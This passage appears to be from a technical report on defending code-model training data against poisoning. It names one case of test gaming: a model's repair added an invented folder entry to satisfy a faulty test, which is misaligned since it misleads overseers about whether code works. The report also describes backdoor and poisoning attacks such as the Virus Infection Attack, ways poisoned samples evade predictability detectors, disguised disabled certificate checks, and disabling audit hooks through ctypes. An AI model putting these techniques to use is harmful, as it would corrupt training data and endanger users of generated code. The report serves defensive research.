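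Very little poison got through the filter. Liang and colleagues describe the infection rate as below 0.1%, although their tables include values up to 1.1%. The poisoned models usually misbehaved when a request concerned the poisoned topic or contained the trigger, but few ordinary requests do either. Among more than 4.3 million requests in existing datasets, between 0.00% and 0.24% concerned the poisoned topic, depending on the dataset and the attack. They conclude that putting more poison in the original training data would not help the attacker, because the attacker does not choose the requests.

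To get around this, the Virus Infection Attack inserts the payload into ordinary training samples on unrelated subjects. It places the payload after common phrases, sometimes adding a sentence or two to make it fit. The model learns to repeat the payload in answers to many kinds of requests. In the strongest settings, infection rates for the three payloads without a trigger were 62%, 86% and 88%. For the versions with triggers, most rates were between 50% and 79%.

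Under this attack, the poisoned model obeyed its trigger less often for two of the three triggered behaviours, unless half of the poisoned samples were of the usual kind. A detector that looked for sudden jumps in the text's predictability found 87% of the poisoned samples when the payload was inserted at random places, but it also flagged 14% of the clean ones. It found only 29% of the poisoned samples after the researchers chose the places more carefully and smoothed the transitions.

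Other experiments also found that ordinary backdoors rarely spread through generated text. *Pay Attention to the Triggers (2025)* reports that earlier backdoors largely did not pass to a second model trained on the first one's answers, but did when the attacker could guess what kind of requests the team would use and chose the triggers accordingly. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation (2026)* found that a backdoor that made a model refuse requests transferred weakly or not at all through text, but much better when the second model learned from the first one's probabilities for each possible next token. An execution filter works on finished programs, so the text results are the relevant ones.

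All the payloads in the Virus Infection Attack were sentences, such as the claim that OpenAI is the best technology company. Code data might behave differently because every request concerns programming, and a payload for a common operation such as reading a file is relevant to many more requests than a politician's name is. Suppose 1% of the tasks involve opening a file by name and a poisoned model leaves out the path check in half of them. Then 0.5% of its responses are poisoned. Leaving out the check doesn't change the results on ordinary inputs, so those responses pass the tests about as often as the others. The poisoned share therefore stays at about 0.5%, or 500 samples in a dataset of 100,000 pairs.

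A model may also be able to pass on a habit through data with no visible payload. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation (2026)*, a model with a preference for cats wrote code. Researchers removed every sample with the word "cat" and used another model to find subtler references, but a model trained on the remaining code still picked up the preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact (2026)* attributes such effects to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model. A preference for cats is also very different from a habit of writing insecure code. If insecure habits did spread this way, testing the data could not reveal it, and the team would have to test the trained model.

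The table gives estimates for payloads that leave ordinary results unchanged. The estimates are inferences from the evidence above, and nobody has measured them for code.

| Route | Poison that reaches the filter | Likely survival rate b |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded pairs with the attacker's tests | Everything the attacker contributes | Close to 100% |
| Downloaded pairs with new tests | Everything the attacker contributes | About the same as for correct clean code |
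| Seed code that only inspires tasks | Almost no payloads, but some tasks may invite a flaw | About a |
| Seed code in the prompt for the solution | Unknown, possibly a lot | About a |
| Poisoned model with a trigger | Almost none | About a |
| Poisoned model without a trigger | At most the share of tasks of the poisoned kind | About a |
| Poisoned model with payloads hidden in unrelated samples | Possibly most samples, judging by results for prose | Depends on what the payload does when it runs |

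### The missing experiment

The obvious way to check these estimates is to run poisoned instruction pairs through an execution filter and count how many pass. No published study seems to have done this. Searches turned up attacks on code models, defences that inspect code or model internals, and recommendations, such as Hossen and colleagues' suggestion to run generated code in a controlled environment to catch harmful commands.

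The closest study tests a different kind of filter. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately wrong text and code to programs that collect training data from the web. About two thirds of its code samples (66.5%) contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. The researchers ran the code through the cleaning steps used for StarCoder2's training data, which check licences, syntax, structure and duplicates. These steps passed 93.6% of the poisoned samples and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. At those rates, filtering would reduce a 1% share of poisoned samples only to 0.99%.

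An execution filter would probably do better on this material, because tests can find broken logic. The result shows that a filter built for quality may detect almost no poison, but it does not provide a value of b for any of the payloads discussed here.

### A trial with planted poison

A team can measure b for its own pipeline by planting poisoned solutions and counting how many pass. Each planted solution should have a secure twin that solves the same task and differs only in the payload. Without the twin, the team could not tell whether a rejected solution failed because of its payload or because the task was hard to test.

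PoisonPy provides such twins, but many are fragments that someone would first have to complete. CWEval's secure and insecure solutions are full functions. The trial should also cover the other classes of poison, such as payloads that need a network, are placed in docstrings or run only under a rare condition.

The twins have to go through the same steps as real candidates. If the pipeline's model writes the tests, it should write several sets for each twin, because the verdict can change from one set to the next. A second run with tests chosen to suit the insecure twin simulates an attacker who supplies both the solution and the tests. The team should run the secure and insecure twins in separate batches, because a step that removes near-duplicates could otherwise delete one of them before the filter runs.

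The planted samples must never reach the released data. The safest arrangement is to run them through a copy of the pipeline that writes its output elsewhere and has no connection to the training files. The team should keep a list of the planted samples outside the code, since a label in a comment could influence the model that writes the tests. Before each release, a script can use the list to search the dataset for exact and near copies. Payloads that send data or install packages should contact only a harmless server inside the sandbox.

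For each class, the team counts four outcomes. The numbers here are invented, for a class with 200 pairs of twins.

| | Insecure twin passes | Insecure twin fails |
|---|---|---|
| Secure twin passes | 150 | 12 |
| Secure twin fails | 18 | 20 |

The insecure twins pass 168 times out of 200, so b is 84%, and the secure twins pass 81% of the time. The difference comes entirely from the 30 pairs with different verdicts, which split 12 to 18. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time, so there is no good evidence that the filter distinguishes between the twins.

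The 81% is too high to use as a when predicting the poison share, because the secure twins are carefully written solutions and most of the clean candidates in the pipeline are not. With b = 84% and the pipeline's own a of 24.1%, filtering raises a poison share of 1% to 3.4%.

Some classes may have no survivors at all, which does not prove that b is zero. If the true survival rate is x, the chance that none of n independent samples pass is (1 − x)^n. The largest x that still has a 5% chance of producing no survivors solves

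(1 − x)^n = 0.05

If none of n sampled poisoned solutions passes the filter, the 95% upper confidence bound on the pass rate is approximately 3/n for large n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. With no survivors among 30 samples, the true rate could be as high as 10%, so 100 of an attacker's 1,000 poisoned solutions might get through. With none among 300, the upper bound is 1%, or 10 solutions.

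The upper bound is valid only if the samples are independent. If all the solutions made from a template pass or fail together, 300 solutions from ten templates may behave more like ten samples, and the upper bound is then about 26%. Running several sets of tests on the same twin does not increase n either.

If some samples survive, the team can use a standard confidence interval for a proportion. Three survivors out of 60 give an estimate of 5%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 14%.

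A report on the trial should give, for each class:

- the number of twins and how many different payloads they contain
- the four outcomes, and an interval or upper bound for b
- the share of surviving poisoned responses that the pipeline picked for the final dataset
- the reasons why insecure twins failed, such as a wrong answer, a timeout or a missing package

It should also state *a* for the ordinary candidates, who or what wrote the tests, and the sandbox's settings. The reasons for failure matter because some, such as a missing package, are temporary.

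An average survival rate over all classes would be misleading because it depends on how many samples of each class the team planted. An attacker can choose the class with the highest survival rate, so that is the rate to plan for.

Attackers can also revise a payload that the filter rejects. Zhang and colleagues found that only 16.4% of pages from crawler tarpits, which trap web crawlers in endless generated text, passed the cleaning steps for web text. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised this to 91.9%. But when Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, survival did not rise significantly. A team should therefore give someone a few days to rework the rejected twins, run them through the filter again, and report both results.

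## Adding security tests to the filter

The ordinary tests for `read_plain`, the file reader without a path check, never use a file name that leads out of the folder, so the filter keeps the function. A security test would supply such a name and fail the solution if the secret came back. Adding tests of this kind takes five steps:

1. Pick the samples where a weakness is possible.
2. Name the likely weakness by its CWE number.
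3. Write a test with hostile input, working from the instruction and not from the solution.
4. Run the test on two reference solutions that both do the task. The secure one must pass and the insecure one must fail.
5. Keep a solution only if it passes the functional tests and the security test.

### Finding the weakness to test for

If KodCode is typical, fewer than 3% of the tasks in an instruction dataset involve security, so most pairs can skip the other steps. An instruction may not reveal the risk, as with the calculator that uses `eval`, so a team should also search the solutions for operations such as opening files, starting programs and querying databases. If a model sorts the pairs, the team should first remove the comments, since an attacker could use them to mislead the model.

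Naming the weakness is harder, because a task describes what code should do rather than the kind of flaw described in a CWE entry. Al Mamun and Uddin searched MITRE's 944 entries using the descriptions of the 119 CWEval tasks, and the right entry was among the five best matches for only 47.1% of the tasks.

They then had a model rewrite every entry using words programmers use. The original entry for CWE-117, for example, describes a product that does not "neutralize" external input, and the new version describes user-supplied data going straight into a log. For each task, a model also sketched a plausible insecure solution and explained what was wrong with it. The search used this sketch and the task description, and a model ranked the 20 closest entries. The right entry was now among the top five for 89.1% of the tasks.

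Every CWEval task has a weakness, so this search never needs to return an empty result. On a real dataset, it would return five entries even for a function that sorts a list. A filter needs a way to decide that no entry applies, because bad suggestions can do harm. In one JavaScript task, working solutions fell from 15 to 4 out of 20 when advice about path traversal was included.

### Writing and checking the test

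In Al Mamun and Uddin's method, SecGent, a testing agent writes the tests before any code exists. The agent is a language model that is given the task, the function's signature and the five CWE entries. It writes one functional test and one security test, each of which may try several inputs. For the security test, it picks the weakness whose hostile input and visible damage best fit the task. A program checks that each test is valid code, calls the function properly and contains at least one assertion. If not, the agent gets one more attempt. The tests then stay fixed, and a coding agent writes the solution without seeing them.

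These checks show only that a test runs, so step 4 checks that it can detect the weakness. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) carried out this step for 22 tasks in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*. Each task had a secure solution and an insecure variant that still did what the task required. The secure solution had to pass every test, and the variant had to fail at least one security test. Both ran three times in fresh sandboxes, because a test that depends on timing or chance can give different results on different runs. Language models and three doctoral students then reviewed the tests.

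For the file reader, `read_checked` is the secure reference and `read_plain` is the insecure one. The test below uses the folders and files from the functional tests, including the `secret.txt` outside `docs`.

```python
def keeps_secret(read):
    names = ["../secret.txt", "reports/../../secret.txt",
             str(root / "secret.txt")]
    for name in names:
        try:
            if "heron" in str(read(docs, name)):
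                return False
        except Exception:
            pass
    return True
```

The third name is a path that starts at the root of the file system. When Python joins a folder to such a path, it drops the folder, so the name leads outside the folder without any "..".

The task doesn't specify how a solution should refuse, so the test accepts an error, an empty string or `None`. But if someone forgot to create `secret.txt`, `read_plain` would stop with a "file not found" error, which the test would count as a refusal. The insecure reference would then pass, and step 4 would expose the faulty test.

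The table shows the results for the two references, for `read_guarded`, which rejects only names that start with two dots, and for `read_nothing`, which always returns an empty text.

| Function | Functional tests | Security test |
|---|---|---|
| `read_plain` | Pass | Fail |
| `read_checked` | Pass | Pass |
| `read_guarded` | Pass | Fail |
| `read_nothing` | Fail | Pass |

### Code that is safe because it does nothing

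`read_nothing` shows why a filter needs functional tests as well as security tests. Code that never opens a file can't leak one, so a filter with only security tests would let useless code into the dataset.

Models do produce such code. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) describes a task that asks for a set of files, each containing a random number. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote a working function with a path traversal weakness. The researchers then applied CodeGuard+, a method that steers the model towards secure code as it writes, and the new version contained only the imports and the function's first line.

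On one benchmark, a model had written 146 solutions that worked but were insecure. Dai and colleagues applied four methods for making them safer, and 183 of the results were secure but no longer worked. They read these cases and found that the method had removed the risky code in 60% to 92% of them, depending on the method. The models were small and are now old, and the security judgements came from scanners, but any system that rewards only security creates the same incentive to remove risky code.

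Some solutions block an attack but also reject legitimate input. When given CWE entries with CWEval's HTTP header task, Qwen3-Coder-30B correctly blocked line breaks, but in four of five attempts it also rejected ordinary values, such as a list of two languages. Functional tests should therefore include varied legitimate inputs. For the file reader, a solution that bans every slash fails the test that reads `reports/may.txt`.

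### Security tests in the prompt and as feedback

Liang and colleagues measured the effect of showing a model security tests while it writes code. They tested five models on 31 Python tasks covering 16 CWE entries. Four were Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They split the tests for each task into visible and hidden sets that used different kinds of attack, so a model could not pass the hidden tests by memorising inputs.

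When the prompt included the visible tests, the share of solutions that passed all the hidden tests rose by an average of 19.3 percentage points across nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was from 22.2% to 73.3%. The share fell in two combinations, including a drop from 89.1% to 81.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A general reminder to write secure code was even less reliable, helping one model but halving another's score.

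The researchers also tested feedback on failed tests. A model wrote a first draft from the task alone, and if the draft failed a visible test, the model saw the failure and could revise the code up to twice. Every kind of feedback started from the same 465 drafts, so any difference came from the revisions. Sending all the error messages repaired 83 drafts and broke three good ones. Sending at most two failures, security failures first, repaired 80 and broke none. Compared draft by draft, each of these two kinds of feedback beat the other on six drafts.

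Security feedback sometimes broke working drafts. Fifteen stopped working after the full error messages and eight after the shorter ones, though most of these drafts had been insecure to begin with. In one path traversal task, the security-first feedback led to a solution that was safe but could no longer delete files in nested folders. With only 31 tasks, none of the differences between methods was statistically significant.

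The hidden tests matter most for a filter because they show how many solutions pass a decent set of security tests but are still wrong.

| What the model had | Passed the visible tests | Of these, failed a hidden test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 213 | 12 | 5.6% |
| The task and the visible tests | 389 | 73 | 18.8% |
| The task, then all error messages | 360 | 49 | 13.6% |
| The task, then up to two failures | 360 | 50 | 13.9% |

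The share was more than three times as high when the model had seen the tests. This may be partly because harder tasks got through, but a model can also write code that fits the examples it has seen. A pipeline that puts security tests in its prompts should reserve other tests, with different attacks, for the filter.

The file-reader test has a gap of this kind. A solution might work out the full path and check that it begins with the text of the folder's path. This check blocks all three names in the test. But the path of a neighbouring folder, `docs-old`, also begins with the path of `docs`, so `../docs-old/secret.txt` gets through.

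### How much SecGent's tests contributed

If a solution fails SecGent's tests, the coding agent may propose up to two repairs. SecGent keeps a repair only if it fixes failures in one kind of test without causing new ones in the other. CWEval's own tests, which the agents never see, determine the final result.

With SecGent, the four open-weight models wrote code that both worked and was secure in 71.6% of attempts, compared with 51.7% when given only the task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 81.2% to 92.1%. The CWE entries in the prompt account for most of the gain. Without the repairs, the open-weight models scored less than two points lower, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 89.4%.

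The repairs mostly fixed broken code. Across all five models, 71 solutions became both working and secure, and 66 of these had not worked before. Only ten repairs made a solution secure without also improving its function.

SecGent's security tests therefore did little to turn working insecure code into secure code, which is the kind of code a filter needs to catch. The CWE entries may have already prevented most of the flaws. Al Mamun and Uddin also skipped step 4 and recommend it for future work. The experiment does not show how well such tests would catch insecure solutions written without the CWE entries.

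### From helping a model to judging its output

Both studies try to get better code from a non-malicious model, while a filter screens finished solutions, some of which may come from an attacker, so several design choices change.

A filter should require every test to pass, because it can discard a solution that fails. SecGent has to return something, so it keeps a repair that still fails one test as long as it is an improvement. Discarding also avoids errors that repair can introduce. One of SecGent's generated tests wrongly expected a listing of a folder's contents to include the folder's own name. Gemma-4-26B's solution was correct, but the repair added an invented entry to the listing to satisfy the test. A filter would only have discarded the correct solution.

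Missing tests are a more serious problem in a filter. With the open-weight models, about one task in six had no usable tests, for example because the test file could not be imported, and SecGent then returns its first draft of the code. A filter that accepted untested samples in the same way would give attackers a reason to choose tasks that are hard to test. The filter should instead drop security-relevant samples that have no working test, or send them to a person for review.

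The finished solution is also available during filtering. The team can use it to pick samples and identify the weakness, as long as the test's expected results come from the instruction.

### Good solutions that fail

Security tests also reject some secure code. The best audit is in SUSVIBES, whose security tests came from the developers who fixed the original vulnerabilities. In a check like step 4, Zhao and colleagues first kept only tasks where the vulnerable version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the fixed version passed both. Five software engineers then reviewed the tests for the remaining 200 tasks.

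The engineers found that 6.5% of the tests were tied to the original developer's way of fixing the flaw. Another 44.0% checked the right property but might reject some unusual secure solutions. The remaining 49.5% would accept every secure solution. The engineers judged that editing could fix 92.1% of the second group. After the revisions, 186 of the 200 tasks remained.

Step 4 does not reveal this fault, because all of these tests had passed the check with a secure and an insecure version. One secure reference shows only that the test accepts that solution. If the file-reader test required a `ValueError`, `read_checked` would pass, but an equally safe function that raises a `PermissionError` would fail. Two or three secure references that reject unsafe input in different ways would expose such a test.

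The audit counted tests that might reject good code but did not measure how much good code they reject. SecGent's results allow a rough estimate for generated tests. About 430 of Gemma-4-26B's 595 first drafts passed CWEval's functional and security tests, and the other 165 were bad. But 270 drafts failed at least one of the generated tests or did not build. At most 165 of these were bad, so at least 105 were good, about a quarter of all the good drafts. The same arithmetic gives at least 97 of 387 good drafts for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 10 of 532 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures include failures of the functional test, and nobody had checked the tests against references.

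If 2,700 of 100,000 pairs involve security, losing a quarter of them would discard about 675 good pairs. That is under 1% of the dataset, but a large share of the pairs that teach a model secure habits. Since one wrong test can reject all ten responses to a task, the filter could remove some kinds of task altogether.

Rejecting some clean solutions weakens the protection only a little. Suppose security tests reject 80% of the poisoned solutions that pass the functional tests, and a quarter of the clean ones. The odds that a remaining solution is poisoned then fall to 0.2/0.75, or about 27% of their former value, compared with 20% if the tests rejected no clean code. Tests that reward unsafe behaviour are worse. Ten of SecGent's repairs to the open-weight models' code turned a good solution into a bad one, and in five of these a security test had required unsafe behaviour. One test required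 ten bytes of content from a buffer that held five. In a filter, such a test would discard secure solutions and keep insecure ones.

### Attacking code that scanners have cleared

Static scanners use fewer resources than security tests because they analyze code without running it, but they miss many vulnerabilities. In a sample that Dai and colleagues checked by hand, CodeQL found 2 of the 21 vulnerable programs and Bandit, a scanner for Python, found 3. Using a language model instead did not solve the problem, because Llama 3.3 classified every program as vulnerable, including the safe ones.

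Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, tested what running attacks adds to static scanning. They ran the scanners Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three collections of security-related code, and 654 files produced no warning. GPT-5.4-nano then looked for weaknesses in those 654 files and named 394 candidates in 235 of them. An agent based on the same model wrote an attack for each candidate and ran it in a container without network access. The attack had to visibly cause damage, such as a read outside the permitted folder. A candidate counted as confirmed if at least three of five independent runs succeeded.

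The attacks confirmed 120 candidates in 83 files, so the agent could demonstrate a weakness in 12.7% of the files that both scanners had cleared. Including partial successes, the total is 95 files, or 14.5%. The scanners gave no warnings for weak random number generators (CWE-338) anywhere in the collection, but the agent confirmed all 15 candidates. It confirmed only 7 of 35 path traversal candidates.

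A test that attacks the code can also detect a disguised vulnerability. CodeBreaker's `verify=flag` hides the disabled certificate check from scanners, but a function containing it still accepts an untrusted certificate from a test server inside the sandbox. The server only needs a connection within the container, so the team can keep blocking outside traffic.

The 12.7% is not an estimate for ordinary training data, because 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses came from RedCode, a benchmark of deliberately risky code. A failed attack is also weak evidence that code is safe, because the agent may have written a poor attack or lacked a service it needed. Pourleyli and colleagues state that such code may still be vulnerable. No person checked the successful attacks.

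The attacks used about 72 million tokens, roughly 180,000 for each candidate, and took 18 hours. That is practical for a few thousand security-relevant samples but not for millions. Because the agent reads the solution, it can find a flaw that the instruction doesn't hint at, such as the `eval` call in a calculator. The agent works best as a second check on solutions that have already passed the security test.

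### What security tests cannot reach

A security test checks for a weakness that someone has named. SecGent's search missed the benchmark's entry for 13 of the 119 CWEval tasks, although it found another relevant entry for four of them. SecGent then writes one security test for one weakness, so a second flaw in the same function may go untested. An attacker who knows which weaknesses a pipeline tests for can choose a different one.

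Hostile input also does not expose the factorial function that steals data, and a test writer has no reason to try order number 990017. Finding such payloads requires checking what the program does while it runs, or testing it on far more inputs.

The model that writes the tests may itself be poisoned. If it has learned to treat a disabled certificate check as normal, it will probably not write a test that catches one. No published experiment seems to cover this case. The closest evidence is a warning from Pourleyli and colleagues, who used one model both to name weaknesses and to confirm them. The model confirmed every candidate for two types of weak random numbers, perhaps because it relied on the same surface clues both times.

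Step 4 offers some protection if the references come from a source the team trusts. A poisoned model can leave out a test or write an empty one, but the insecure reference passes an empty test, so the check rejects that test. If the same model also writes the references, it can present the insecure version as secure, and the check then approves a test that requires the payload. A team can write references by hand for the weaknesses it cares about most and reuse them across tasks. CWEval's paired solutions are a possible starting point.

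## Adding sanitizers

A sanitizer adds checks for operations that are wrong in any program, such as writing past the end of an array, and stops the program with a report when one occurs. Unlike a security test, it does not require anyone to decide beforehand how a safe solution should respond to hostile input. An execution filter needs almost no changes to use a sanitizer, because the stopped program ends with a non-zero exit code, which the filter already treats as a failure.

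### How AddressSanitizer works

In C and C++, a program can write past the end of an array without raising an error. This overwrites whatever is next in memory, and a test can still pass if it doesn't check that memory. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) describes a tool from Google that stops the program as soon as a bad access occurs.

The tool keeps a map of the program's memory, called shadow memory, in which each byte describes eight bytes of the program's own. A 0 means that the program may use all eight, a number k from 1 to 7 that it may use only the first k, and a negative number that it may use none. The compiler inserts a check before reads and writes. For an access of eight bytes, it looks like this:

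```c
entry = (char *)((address >> 3) + offset);
if (*entry != 0)
    report_and_stop(address);
```

The shift divides the address by eight, and adding the fixed offset gives a location in the map. Accesses smaller than eight bytes need one more comparison, with k.

AddressSanitizer leaves guard zones around each object and marks them as forbidden in the map. Without these zones, two arrays could lie side by side, and running off the end of one would lead into memory that the program may use, so the map would not reveal the error. The compiler adds the zones around local and global variables, and a special version of `malloc` adds them around the memory it reserves.

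The other common bug is using freed memory through an old pointer, when it already contains something new. AddressSanitizer marks freed memory as forbidden and delays its reuse by putting it in a queue, which holds 256 MB by default.

Some errors still get through. A write far beyond an array can jump over the guard zone into another object, and a program that reserves and frees a lot of memory can push a freed block out of the queue before using the old pointer to it. The fields of a single structure have no guard zones between them, so text that overflows from one field into the next goes undetected.

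Google began testing its Chromium browser with AddressSanitizer in May 2011, and in ten months it found more than 300 previously unknown bugs. Of these, 210 were uses of freed memory. Serebryany and colleagues name fuzzing and regular runs of the existing unit tests as the two main sources of the reports. Some ordinary tests had therefore been passing despite causing memory errors.

### A name that is too long

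Suppose a task asks for a C function that writes a greeting. The solution below copies the name into a 16-byte buffer, and its test uses a short name.

```c
#include <assert.h>
#include <stdio.h>
#include <string.h>

void greet(const char *name, char *out, size_t size) {
    char buffer[16];
    strcpy(buffer, name);
    snprintf(out, size, "Hello, %s!", buffer);
}

int main(void) {
    char out[80];
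    greet("Alice", out, sizeof out);
    assert(strcmp(out, "Hello, Alice!") == 0);
}
```

`strcpy` copies a C string up to and including its terminating zero byte, however long the string is. "Alice" needs six bytes, so the run contains no invalid memory access and the test passes with or without AddressSanitizer.

A 40-character name needs 41 bytes, so 25 bytes land outside the 16-byte buffer. AddressSanitizer stops the program at the copy. An ordinary build might crash too, since many compilers place a value after local arrays and check whether it has changed when the function returns. The sanitizer makes more of a difference with a 16-character name, where only the final zero byte falls outside the buffer and an ordinary build may return the correct greeting and pass.

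Neither long name helps the filter unless a test supplies it. A sanitizer catches more errors on the inputs it is given but adds no new inputs, so a filter that runs this solution only on "Alice" keeps it in both builds. SecureVibeBench avoided this problem because it already had a program known to trigger each flaw. A training pipeline has to generate such inputs itself, for instance by fuzzing.

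### Undefined behaviour and uninitialised memory

UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer looks for other silent errors in C and C++. It checks for operations that the language leaves undefined, such as using a null pointer or adding 1 to the largest value a signed integer can hold. Integer overflow can be a security problem. If a program multiplies two numbers to work out how much memory to reserve, an overflow can produce a buffer that is far too small.

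The default settings of UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer are poorly suited to filtering. According to LLVM's manual page, *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer*, most checks print a message and let the program continue. The program can still exit with code zero, in which case the solution passes. The option `-fno-sanitize-recover=all` makes the program stop instead. The defaults also leave out unsigned integer overflow, because C defines its result. Careful programmers use unsigned types for sizes, so catching a dangerous multiplication in a size calculation may require a separate option, `-fsanitize=unsigned-integer-overflow`, which also reports harmless code.

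MemorySanitizer detects the use of memory that a program reserved but never filled. Such memory may still contain old data, which a function can reveal by copying a half-filled record to its output. The tool reports an error when, for example, the program makes a decision based on an unfilled value. LLVM's manual page, *MemorySanitizer*, warns that the tool can report errors that don't exist unless the team has also rebuilt every library the program uses. MemorySanitizer also needs its own build because Clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler, cannot combine it with AddressSanitizer.

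The table gives the overheads reported in the original papers and in LLVM's manual, including the manual's page on the first tool, *AddressSanitizer*. The third tool, *MemorySanitizer*, has the same name as its paper.

| Tool | Running time | Memory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | 1.73 times | 3.4 times, without the queue | Serebryany and colleagues |
| AddressSanitizer | About 2 times | Depends on the program | LLVM |
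| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | "Small" cost | No figure | LLVM |
| MemorySanitizer | 2.5 times | 2 times | *MemorySanitizer* |
| MemorySanitizer | About 3 times | 2 times | LLVM |

Memory use can grow by a much larger factor for small programs. In Serebryany and colleagues' measurements, one program's memory use grew from 17 MB to 371 MB. That is still manageable for short solutions to programming tasks, and generating the solutions probably takes far more compute than running them twice.

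### Hooks for Python

StarCoder2-Instruct's data is Python, where sanitizers would find almost nothing. Python raises an error when a list index is out of range, so a functional test that triggers an out-of-range access already fails. Memory errors are still possible in libraries written in C, such as NumPy, but those bugs would be in the library rather than the solution.

The likely payloads in Python are injection, path traversal and unsafe deserialisation. Unsafe deserialisation means rebuilding objects from stored data that an attacker may have written. Python's `pickle` module is the usual example, because the data can make it call almost any function. All three payloads end in an operation that Python permits. A team can watch these operations with a hook, a function that runs just before each one and can inspect its details.

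Python has had built-in audit hooks since version 3.8. The interpreter calls them with the name of an event and its arguments. These events matter most here:

| Event | What the program is doing | What the hook receives |
|---|---|---|
| `open` | Opening a file | The path and the mode |
| `subprocess.Popen`, `os.system` | Starting another program | The command |
| `socket.connect` | Connecting to another computer | The address |
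| `pickle.find_class` | Loading a class or function named in pickle data | The module and the name |
| `exec` | Running code, including through `eval` | The compiled code |

There is no event for the text of a database query, so detecting SQL injection requires a wrapper around the database library.

The hook below reports any attempt to open a file outside a given folder. It uses the folders and functions from the file-reading example.

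```python
import os, sys

def watch_files(folder):
    allowed = os.path.realpath(folder)

    def hook(event, args):
        if event == "open" and isinstance(args[0], (str, bytes)):
            path = os.path.realpath(os.fsdecode(args[0]))
            if os.path.commonpath([allowed, path]) != allowed:
                os.write(2, b"file opened outside the folder\n")
                os._exit(86)

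    sys.addaudithook(hook)

watch_files(docs)
read_plain(docs, "reports/may.txt")  # no report
read_plain(docs, "../secret.txt")    # ends the process with code 86
```

The hook runs before Python opens the file, so it reports the attempt even if `secret.txt` does not exist. The call to `os._exit` ends the process immediately, whereas a solution could catch an ordinary error and continue.

Like AddressSanitizer, this hook reports a flaw only when a test triggers it, so it reports nothing if the tests use only ordinary file names. It also needs a rule about which folder is allowed, because some programs legitimately open files one folder up, whereas a write past the end of an array is always an error.

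The existing tests are enough for payloads that act on ordinary input. The factorial function that steals data has to open a connection, which no factorial needs. The IP payload hides its failed connection in a closed sandbox by ignoring the error, but the hook receives the event before the attempt. A rule for network access should also cover `socket.getaddrinfo`, which looks up a server's name, because without a network the payload may get no further than that. A hook on `exec` would report the calculator that uses `eval` the first time it evaluates a formula, even a harmless one. The payload that waits for order number 990017 would still go undetected because its code never runs.

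An audit hook runs in the same process as the solution, so hostile code can disable it, for example through `ctypes`, which can change the interpreter's memory directly. Monitoring from outside the process is safer. In 2022, OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, introduced an experimental detector of this kind called SystemSan. It traces a program's requests to the operating system and reports when the fuzzer's input has caused a shell to run a command. This works for programs in any language.

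The same project produced `pysecsan`, a set of detectors for Python that inspect the arguments of risky calls. Snyk dates its latest release, 0.1.0, to September 2022, and the package index Ecosyste.ms lists only that version, with 17 downloads in a month. A team would do better to write its own hooks and borrow ideas from `pysecsan`.

### Jazzer's detectors for Java

Java has a more mature set of detectors in Jazzer, an open-source fuzzer from Code Intelligence. The detectors hook Java's own library functions. Toffalini, Holz and colleagues (2026) report in *Jazzer* that OSS-Fuzz ran the fuzzer on 205 open-source projects over three years, which led to 1,217 confirmed and fixed security issues.

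JUG Switzerland's *Fuzzing Java with Jazzer* (2022) lists early detectors for insecure deserialisation and for injection into operating system commands and LDAP queries (searches of a user directory), among others. At the time, the command detector ignored the arguments passed to a program. Version 0.12.0 added a detector for SQL injection, according to Code Intelligence's *Changelog*, and LinuxLinks' *Jazzer* now also lists path traversal and server-side request forgery.

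Code Intelligence stopped maintaining the open-source version of Jazzer but later reversed the decision, according to *Jazzer+LibAFL* by Team Atlanta, which used the tool in a US government competition. The team saw no substantial new features afterwards. New versions still appear, and the most recent one in MvnRepository's *Group*, a list of the company's packages, is from 24 February 2026.

Jazzer's detectors work differently from the Python hook above. One of them looks for programs that let a user choose which Java class to load. It reports an error only if the program loads a class named exactly `jaz.Zer`, which Jazzer provides for this purpose. Harmless programs would not normally load that class, so there are few false alarms, but a vulnerable program triggers no report until some input contains the name.

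This seriously limits even a fuzzer. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) reports that Jazzer, run with its default settings, triggered only eight of 54 known vulnerabilities (14.8%). It often reached the risky call but failed to build an input that met the detector's condition. Functional tests would do worse, because nobody writes them with `jaz.Zer` in mind. A filter that has only ordinary inputs is better off with rules like the one for the folder, although they raise more false alarms.

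### Flaws that break no rule

Some insecure code performs no operation that a sanitizer could forbid. MD5 is a poor choice for storing passwords, but many programs use it legitimately to check whether a file has changed. Python's `requests` library has a documented setting that turns off certificate checks. A function that shows any invoice to any user reads the database in the same way as one that first checks who owns the invoice.

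A team can write its own rules for disabled certificate checks and MD5. A wrapper around `requests.get` can report every call that turns off certificate checks, including those that CodeBreaker disguises. A wrapper around MD5 would also report file integrity checks, so someone would have to sort the reports by purpose.

Missing authorisation is harder to detect, since the code contains nothing for a sanitizer to wrap. Only the people who run the application know who may see an invoice, unless someone has written a security test that logs in as the wrong user. Wu and colleagues' agents almost always failed on information exposure, so this gap is large.

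### Using the reports in a filter

For C and C++ solutions, the team has to rebuild the code with extra options. A single build can combine the first two tools:

```
clang -g -O1 -fsanitize=address,undefined -fno-sanitize-recover=all solution.c -o check
```

Several settings need attention before the results mean anything:

- **Time limit.** A solution that takes two seconds in an ordinary build may take four in this one, and a limit of three seconds would remove it. The sanitizer run needs its own, longer limit.
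- **Memory limit.** AddressSanitizer claims more than 16 terabytes of address space, although it uses only a tiny part. A sandbox that limits address space with `ulimit` may therefore stop every program at once, while a limit on the container's actual memory use does not have this problem.
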